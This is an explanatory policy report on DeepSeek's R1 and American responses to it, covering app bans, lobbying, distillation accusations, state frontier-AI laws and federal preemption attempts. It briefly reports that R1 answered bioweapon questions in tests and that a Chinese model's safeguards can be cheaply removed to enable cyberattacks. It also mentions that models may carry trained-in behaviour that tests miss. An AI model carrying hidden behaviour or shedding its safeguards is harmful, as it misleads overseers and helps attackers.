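DeepSeek relied on reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1. The model tries a mathematics or programming problem many times, software checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning behind better-than-average attempts more likely. OpenAI had released o1, a model with similar abilities, four months before R1, but kept its method secret. DeepSeek described its method and let anyone download R1.

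The widely cited $5.576 million cost of training DeepSeek-V3 comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure excludes salaries and earlier experiments. DeepSeek later said the additional training for R1 cost $294,000.

Commentators often compare the $5.6 million with estimates of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, before AI became much cheaper. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks DeepSeek's figure against the known relationship between a model's size and the computation it needs. Its formulas predict about 2.5 million chip hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The figure is therefore believable for a single training run, but it is not the full cost of catching up with OpenAI.

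### Why it looked like a warning

On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion of its value, then the largest one-day loss in any company's history. Investors feared that good models would need fewer chips than American companies had planned to buy. President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

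R1 was good evidence that the American lead in models was small, but weaker evidence that export controls had failed. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 controls. In written answers to a House committee, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, said DeepSeek had probably obtained these chips before officials tightened the rules in October 2023. If so, the original controls had allowed the sale of chips good enough to train V3, and the episode supported better controls at least as much as faster development at home.

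### The app and the bans

DeepSeek's privacy policy at the time allowed it to collect users' conversations, uploaded files, email addresses, phone numbers, device details and typing rhythms. American chatbots collected much of the same data. The main difference was that DeepSeek stored its data in China, where a 2017 law obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. In late January the security company Wiz also found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats.

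Governments reacted within days.

| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | Italy | The data protection authority orders DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data |
| 31 January | Texas | Governor Greg Abbott bars the app from state government devices |
| 31 January | Taiwan | The digital ministry tells government agencies not to use it |
| 4 February | Australia | The government bars it from federal government devices |
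| 10–11 February | New York and Virginia | Both governors bar it from state devices |
| Mid-February | South Korea | The privacy regulator has new downloads suspended, until April |
| December 2025 | United States | The annual defence act requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems |

The American bans were bipartisan. Texas and Virginia had Republican governors and New York had a Democratic one, and in Congress a Republican and a Democrat sponsored a bill to keep the app off federal devices. But these measures protected only governments. A Texas official could no longer install the app on a work phone but could still use it at home, as could everyone else in the state. Italy and South Korea could act on behalf of ordinary users because they have general privacy laws and regulators to enforce them, which the United States lacks at the federal level.

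The bans targeted the app, but the model was free to download. Someone who runs R1 on their own computer sends nothing to DeepSeek. Microsoft was offering R1 through its American cloud service by the end of January, even though it barred its employees from using the app.

### Worry and downloads

In its spring 2025 survey, RAND found widespread concern about China leading the world in AI. It contrasted this with Americans' "strong appetite for Chinese technology products", citing DeepSeek's downloads and the fact that a third of adults used TikTok.

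The people who reported high concern may not be the ones who downloaded DeepSeek. In RAND's survey, 28% of adults rated their concern at 5 or lower on the ten-point scale. That is more than 70 million people, far more than it takes to put an app at the top of an app store for a few days. Some people probably downloaded DeepSeek out of curiosity because it was in the news and soon stopped using it.

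Most Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure, yet a Chinese chatbot became the country's most popular new download. People worry about their data more than downloads alone would suggest, but they will accept less inconvenience to protect it than an official would expect from polls alone.

### What American companies asked for

In February 2025 the White House invited suggestions for what became its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, replied on 13 March. The submission compares DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and calls it "state-subsidized, state-controlled". It warns that DeepSeek must comply with Chinese demands for user data, and that Beijing could force it to manipulate its models to cause harm. It offers no evidence of state control beyond the company's obligations under Chinese law. It then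 argues that DeepSeek shows the American lead is narrowing, and makes requests in five areas:

- On state laws, OpenAI wanted relief from the 781 AI bills it counted in state legislatures that year. Companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models.
- On copyright, it wanted the government to defend companies' right to train models on copyrighted work under fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission.
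- On exports, it wanted to keep strict controls on China, make it easier for most other countries to buy American AI, and coordinate bans on Chinese AI infrastructure abroad.
- On infrastructure, it asked for tax credits, loans, faster permits and possibly a national-security waiver from environmental review.
- On government use, it wanted agencies to buy AI faster, with shorter security reviews and temporary waivers.

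The copyright request rests most directly on competition with China. Lehane argued that Chinese developers would use copyrighted data regardless of the law, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Having to pay for licences would put American companies at some disadvantage, but OpenAI was already paying several publishers for their work, and its submission does not estimate how much a wider obligation would slow it down. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* calls the idea that America would immediately lose "absurd". The column's author, Casey Newton, discloses that his partner works at Anthropic and that he has a podcast with *The New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI, but the lack of an estimate is a fair objection regardless of these ties.

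OpenAI's requests on security are hard to reconcile with the warnings about DeepSeek. OpenAI wanted the government to examine foreign models for back doors, while American companies would take part in its proposed partnership on a "purely voluntary" basis. It also wanted agencies to experiment with AI tools on real data before the tools had finished the usual federal security review, which it said took 12 to 18 months and had no clear benefit. A person worried about who sees their tax or health records would have reason to object to that request too, even though the review may well be too slow.

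Newton points out that OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before most people had heard of it. Meta, which released open-weight models, argued that restricting their export would let Chinese companies set the world's standard. Google asked not to be held liable when customers misuse its models.

#### Different conclusions from the same model

Anthropic (2025) thought R1 showed why the government should test powerful models, "foreign or domestic". In Anthropic's own tests, R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking clearly meant harm. Anthropic did not think the model was capable enough to be a direct threat to national security, but wanted officials to prepare for one that was. It asked them to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested models, and said developers should have to test their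 systems if evidence of critical risks emerged.

Anthropic also wanted to widen the American lead, by closing the gap in export controls that let Nvidia sell the H20 to China. This would have hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company, like OpenAI, had an interest in its own advice. But the testing it proposed would have covered its own models too.

Hugging Face (2025), an American company that hosts models for others to download, recommended giving developers of open models public computing power and shared data. It argued that businesses choose open models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and do not tie them to one supplier. This argument also served Hugging Face's business, but in 2026 congressional investigators found that American companies used Chinese models for much the same reasons.

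### The dispute over distillation

By 2026, American officials were more concerned about Chinese companies distilling American models than about them collecting American users' data. To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains another model on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. Distillation is legal in itself and common elsewhere, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing systems.

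In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling AI models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens, often through middlemen who hid where the requests came from, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training-cost figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

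The advisory lists a dozen American models that it says DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. Many of them, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. The advisory also dates the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until September 2025. Despite these errors, the accusation could still be true, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available before R1. But the list doesn't establish how much DeepSeek's surprise success in January 2025 depended on American models.

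People familiar with the industry also disagree about how much distillation matters. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. If the official is right, China would gain less from an American slowdown.

China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In July, Beijing had already accused American companies of training on Chinese examples, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). The comparison is partly fair, because OpenAI had asked for the right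 to learn from other people's work without permission. But a company that publishes its model for anyone to use has given permission that OpenAI and Anthropic have withheld, and using disguised accounts to get around a ban is different from downloading a public file.

The agencies advise AI companies to watch for suspicious prompts and accounts, share intelligence with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Better detection would protect American models, but it would also mean closer monitoring of users, including innocent ones.

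### Chinese models inside American companies

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American businesses that use Chinese open-weight models. They began the investigation in April with letters to companies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the report's three main examples: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

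Some American companies use Chinese models extensively. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges between guests and hosts a day and to summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

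Privacy is a weaker objection to Airbnb's models than it was to DeepSeek's app, because Airbnb keeps them on servers in the United States. The committees accept that running models there substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The chairmen's main concerns are dependence, hidden behaviour and hacking. In a foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they recall that Congress warned about Huawei's network equipment in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

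Chinese AI models are only partly comparable to Huawei's network equipment. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer raises its prices or Beijing restricts exports, so it depends on China mainly for future versions. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model would take six months, which is inconvenient but much easier than rebuilding a phone network. But a modified and renamed model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, and ordinary tests may miss behaviour that its developer trained into it.

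The warning about hacking is more serious. The chairmen cite an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. But anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars, so keeping it out of DoorDash would not keep it from criminals.

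The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring a list of the models inside a product, and building American open-weight alternatives. An American model as cheap and capable as Qwen would probably reduce dependence more than a warning would, since the chairmen found that companies choose Chinese models for practical reasons. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who call the inquiry politically driven and say it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The cost claim is plausible, at least until a comparable American model exists.

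### Did limits on American companies follow?

American AI tools had faced some restrictions before DeepSeek. Maine barred ChatGPT from state devices for six months in 2023, and the House of Representatives banned staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 for fear that it would leak data. After DeepSeek, Washington became more permissive. In August 2025 the federal government accepted an offer of ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. That month Anthropic announced that it would train on consumers' chats unless they opted out, which no federal law prevented. In September the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how several chatbot companies protect children and handle personal data, but the inquiry did not restrict what they could do.

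In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI after the company refused to lift its ban on using it for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The order, which Anthropic challenged in court, was the largest federal action against an American AI company's products, and it was unrelated to protecting users' data from the company.

Congress had made the same distinction between foreign and domestic collectors before DeepSeek. A 2024 law bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive information to companies controlled by China or other adversaries, but lets them sell it to American buyers. Stricter rules for Chinese companies are justified because an American company can challenge a government demand for data in an independent court, and because a foreign intelligence service may use the data for blackmail or espionage. But these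 reasons don't justify the lack of a general privacy law for American companies.

Nationality is also only part of why officials moved so fast. DeepSeek had almost no devoted American users, so a governor could ban it from official phones without annoying voters or costing an American company money. TikTok, which is also Chinese-owned, had tens of millions of them. After years of argument about TikTok's data, Congress passed a law in 2024 to force its owner to sell the app or face a ban. Trump suspended enforcement of that law on the day DeepSeek released R1, and he kept extending the suspension for a year.

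## State AI laws and the federal attempts to block them

Congress has passed few rules for American AI companies, so state legislatures have written most of the existing ones. Legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Many concern particular uses, such as chatbots that talk to children or software that screens job applicants. A handful concern frontier models, and companies have argued that such laws could cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

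### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill to make the largest AI developers guard against catastrophes. In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The American Prospect noted that the $100 million threshold was above the estimated cost of any model then known.

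A developer would have had to protect such a model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. It would also have had to write a safety protocol, publish it with any secrets removed, and follow it. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. Independent auditors would have checked each developer every year, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the thresholds. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeated violation.

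In the open letter *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, urged Wiener to leave AI regulation to the federal government. He argued that federal agencies understand biological and nuclear risks better than states do, and that states would compete with them for scarce experts. He also argued that federal rules would help the United States keep its advantage over China, while a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and might drive engineers out of California.

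Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticise any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Kwon mainly objected to who would regulate. The federal work he pointed to consisted largely of voluntary commitments and a Biden executive order that Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Moving out of California would not have helped a company much, since the bill applied to anyone doing business there.

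The industry was split over the bill. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed it. But eight California Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which called the bill's requirements premature.

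Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 but did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. His stated objection was that the bill covered models based only on their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He also worried about curtailing innovation in California, home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

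DeepSeek soon gave the point about size some support. It trained V3 with roughly a thirtieth of the operations in the bill's threshold.

### Three polls on one bill

Both sides published polls on SB 1047, with opposite results. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59% of Californians in favour in July 2024. A month later, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision that found 28% in favour. Rosenblatt (2024) published that poll with its full wording in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*.

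The institute then wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the results.

| Poll in 2024 | What the question said the bill would do | Case for the bill | Case against | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Require safety tests, and make companies liable for catastrophes if they had not taken proper precautions | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | Red tape, companies leaving, harm to small developers | 59% | 20% |
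| Chamber of Commerce, August | Create an agency to decide how companies can develop AI, and fine small start-ups tens of millions of dollars | None | Companies leaving with investment and jobs | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI and Ball, September | Require safety protocols and audits, create a state board and allow lawsuits by the attorney general | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | More concentrated power, harm to open-source AI | 62% | 25% |

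Each poll had about 1,000 respondents, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. The Chamber's question was misleading about who would pay the fines. A 10% fine on a model that cost over $100 million to train could exceed $10 million, but a company that can afford such a model is not a "small startup". Just before asking about the bill, the pollster also told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs, yet opposition still fell short of a majority.

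AIPI's July question was fairer but not quite neutral. Its wording had opponents accusing the bill's supporters of "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents sound shrill. The joint poll is therefore the most useful of the three, and its result is close to AIPI's own. Support exceeded opposition by 39 points in AIPI's July poll and by 37 in the joint poll, while opposition exceeded support by 18 points in the Chamber's. The joint poll also has a weakness, because AIPI again drew the sample from web panels.

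Many respondents probably learned what the bill was from the question. Few politicians would fear losing their seats over the bill. In July, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for a state representative who supported the bill and 16% less likely, but 47% said it would make no difference.

### What passed in 2025

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report in June 2025. Wiener then reworked his new bill, SB 53, around the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies had made, according to a release from the California Senate. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

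New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million for a model | Over 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply to developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Over 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue over $500 million |
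| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
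| In force from | Vetoed | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 53 has the same computing threshold as SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, so his objection to judging models by size cannot have been decisive. Wiener reduced what the law required by dropping the ban on releasing dangerous models, the audits and the new board. In AIPI's July 2024 poll, a new oversight body had been one of the least popular parts of SB 1047, with 53% support compared with 74% for safety measures in general. A company can comply with SB 53 largely by publishing its practices for managing catastrophic risks and following them. The maximum fine for a violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just reaches the revenue threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies.

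Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI wanted California to accept other governments' rules in place of its own. In August 2025, Lehane asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025). He argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if their American competitors had to follow inconsistent ones. The final law granted a small part of this request by letting state officials accept equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents. It also preempted city and county rules on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, with the state's rules applying instead.

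### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing nearly all laws regulating AI, with no federal rules to replace them. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, later admitted she had not known about the clause and said she would otherwise have voted no.

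Senate Republicans were using a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by a simple majority, but only if its provisions are mainly about spending or revenue. Ted Cruz of Texas therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. By then, 40 attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress opposing the moratorium, and on 27 June 17 Republican governors also opposed it.

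The crucial senator was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's names, images and voices. But an exempted law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics warned that companies would use this phrase to attack child-safety laws in court. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, saying that Congress should not block the states before passing its own laws on children's online safety and privacy.

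Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against.

Republican leaders tried again in November, this time through the annual defence bill. Trump publicly demanded a single federal standard and warned that China would otherwise easily catch up. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general objected, as did Republicans such as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. The bill would also need Democratic votes in the Senate. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill was not the right place for preemption.

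### The executive order of December 2025

Trump acted without Congress on 11 December. His order gave federal agencies several ways to put pressure on states:

- The Justice Department would set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026 and refer them to the task force.
- Agencies could withhold some broadband money and other grants from states with such laws.
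- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard, and the Federal Trade Commission would explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI systems alter truthful answers.
- White House advisers would draft a preemption law for Congress.

JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* describes the two main arguments the order suggests for invalidating state laws in court. One is that federal regulations already override the state laws, which is difficult to argue when there are so few federal regulations on AI. The other is that the state laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of the farms were in other states. Withholding money from states is also legally risky,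 because Congress decides what conditions come with federal grants.

The order did not stop state legislators, who introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Some of the sponsors were Republicans. By mid-June the White House had given no sign of withholding money from any state. The Illinois legislature had almost unanimously passed a bill like those in California and New York that would also require independent auditors to check whether developers follow their own policies, partly reviving a requirement Wiener had given up. Massachusetts legislators were considering penalties of up to $1 million per violation and a 24-hour deadline for reporting urgent safety problems. Voters generally supported both in a poll reported in GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026).

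State legislators had also largely backed away from holding developers responsible for bias in AI systems, after several governors rejected such laws as too burdensome.

### The court cases

The first federal lawsuit was about discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating against people in areas such as employment. The law was due to take effect in June 2026. Musk's company xAI sued over it in April, though Musk had endorsed SB 1047. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

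A Justice Department official said that laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security", in a statement reposted in FindKnowDo's *DOJ Seeks to Block Colorado AI Anti-Discrimination Law*. But the department's main legal claim, which did not involve China, was that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making developers discriminate by race and sex, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). The department objected in particular to an exemption for AI systems that companies use to increase diversity, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains. Winning on that argument would not help the department against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not deal with discrimination.

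After xAI sued, Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against the company until the court had ruled on a request to suspend it (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

In July xAI also sued Minnesota over its ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to turn pictures of real people into realistic nude images. Penalties run up to $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department again supported xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Its support was hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children.

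Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the ban on 4 September, and xAI appealed. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he ruled mainly on the grounds that xAI had waited three months to sue and would not suffer irreparable harm, not on free speech. That question is therefore still open. The judge also stressed that Minnesota had passed the law "democratically and nearly unanimously" (quoted in Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*).

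States can act against AI companies even without AI laws. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October under their states' ordinary consumer-protection laws, accusing it of advertising ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. A federal law that preempts only AI-specific state rules might not block such suits.

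### What Congress offered in return

In March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress to override state AI laws and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. Members of Congress have since proposed more federal regulation in exchange for preemption than the 2025 moratorium included.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft on 4 June. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll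 Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

In July, Obernolte and Franklin returned with the narrower FRONTIER Act, summarised in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a still stronger federal law, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

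| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | No enforcement of most AI laws for ten years | None |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Five years, with limited exemptions, as a condition for broadband money | None |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three years, for laws on developing models | Audits of the largest developers twice a year, disclosure of catastrophic risks |
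| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Uniform national standards instead of a patchwork | Audits, incident reports and risk assessments, depending on the developer's size |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Federal law overrides state AI laws | A legal duty of care, and power to block unsafe models |

None of them had become law by early December 2026. A Senate draft that would let officials block a model differs greatly from the original argument for preemption, that regulation would slow American companies down.

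### One rule or fifty

AI companies usually offer the same model nationwide, and training a different one for each state would be impractical. The strictest large state may therefore set the rules for everyone, including people in states whose legislators rejected them. Fifty sets of rules would also be hardest on start-ups. And states lack the classified information needed to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. These are good reasons for a national law, regardless of competition with China.

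The cost of having fifty sets of state rules depends on how much they differ. ITIF, which generally opposes strict regulation of technology, estimated in 2022 that fifty separate state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. That figure assumed that every state would pass one, which had not happened by 2025. The two state frontier AI laws passed in 2025 have nearly the same thresholds, and a company that reports every serious incident within 24 hours would meet both states' deadlines. The burden is heavier for companies whose products fall under many different state laws on chatbots, hiring and deepfakes.

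The claim about China is a weak argument against existing state laws. SB 53 imposes no waiting period before a release, and Minnesota's ban on fake nudes doesn't slow research. The claim would be stronger if several states required their own approval before a company could release a model, or if judges in different states held developers liable under conflicting standards. Supporters of preemption could fairly say that Congress should act before either happens.

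Governors and attorneys general objected mainly to losing their laws without getting federal rules in return. Congress had failed for years to pass a general privacy law or comprehensive rules for social media, so they had reason to doubt that it would regulate AI during a ten-year moratorium. They also pointed out that states were already dealing with harms such as sexual deepfakes and AI-generated scam calls.

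Republican populists also argued that preemption would favour technology companies they did not trust. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon both opposed the moratorium. DeSantis argued that a president cannot override state laws by executive order. They could all want the United States to beat China without accepting that this requires giving up state laws.

### What voters think of preemption

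People's answers depend on whether a pollster asks who would regulate AI best or whether Washington should stop states from regulating it. In the Chamber of Commerce's 2024 poll, Californians preferred federal to state policy on responsible AI development by 51% to 25%. But when AIPI and Ball asked a month later what should happen if Congress remained inactive, 47% wanted California to take the lead and 34% wanted only the federal government to handle AI, to avoid a patchwork of confusing state laws.

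Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, polled 1,022 voters on a provision in the budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 59% of voters opposed the provision, and Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. Among all voters, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. When the pollster gave the possible loss of protections for children as a reason, 70% of all voters and 68% of Republicans said Congress should not block the states.

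The group opposed the moratorium, but its main question seems to be worded fairly plainly. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte's Constituents Oppose Congressman's Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) deserves less weight because it uses the description that Obernolte's opponents give of what he was doing. It reports that majorities in his district opposed his "efforts to weaken" AI protections.

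Public Citizen found that Americans prefer state governments to Washington by more than three to one. That is hard to reconcile with the Chamber's result, and both organisations had a stake in the answer. By September 2026, Congress was discussing a bargain in which a strong federal law would replace the state ones. None of these questions covered that bargain, which a majority of voters might well accept.

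### What defeated the moratorium

Voters probably disliked the moratorium as much in May 2025, when the House passed it, as in July, when the Senate removed it. But between the two votes, Republican officials with their own reasons to object became involved. The Senate had 53 Republicans, so four of them could remove the clause by voting with every Democrat.

The moratorium probably failed because of concerns about child safety and creators' interests. Blackburn, who cared about both, ended the only compromise that might have saved it. Republican opposition rose from 50% to 68% when Common Sense Media's question mentioned children, which suggests that the child-safety argument also persuaded her party's voters, although the two questions were not identical. Support for states' rights better explains why preemption kept failing. Governors and attorneys general had no particular tie to Tennessee's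 musicians, yet many still opposed preemption in November, when Trump himself was warning about China.

Senators opposed the moratorium less strongly than the 99–1 vote suggests, since even Cruz voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. Public opinion mattered mostly because it let Republican senators side with their governors without angering most of their own voters.

SB 1047 had failed even though 59% of Californians supported it in July 2024, the same share that later opposed the moratorium. Many of the leading Democrats who wrote to Newsom wanted him to veto the bill. In 2025, by contrast, 17 Republican governors sided with the public and told Republican senators that they opposed the moratorium.

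## Data centres and industry money in the 2026 midterm elections

By 2026, many Americans lived near a proposed data centre. Data centres are buildings full of computers, and the largest ones for training and running AI models can use as much electricity as a city. Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres in 2026, according to *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026). Local governments have a say over most of these projects, so opponents can fight one without persuading anyone in Washington.

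### Why Washington wants them built quickly

The American lead over China is much larger in computing power than in models, but chips need buildings and electricity. China has been adding power plants far faster than the United States, so an electricity shortage could reduce the advantage American companies get from better chips. They could build data centres abroad, but American officials would then have less control over who uses the chips and how well the models are protected from theft. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) begins by stating that national security will depend on data centres, but that Americans "don't want them".

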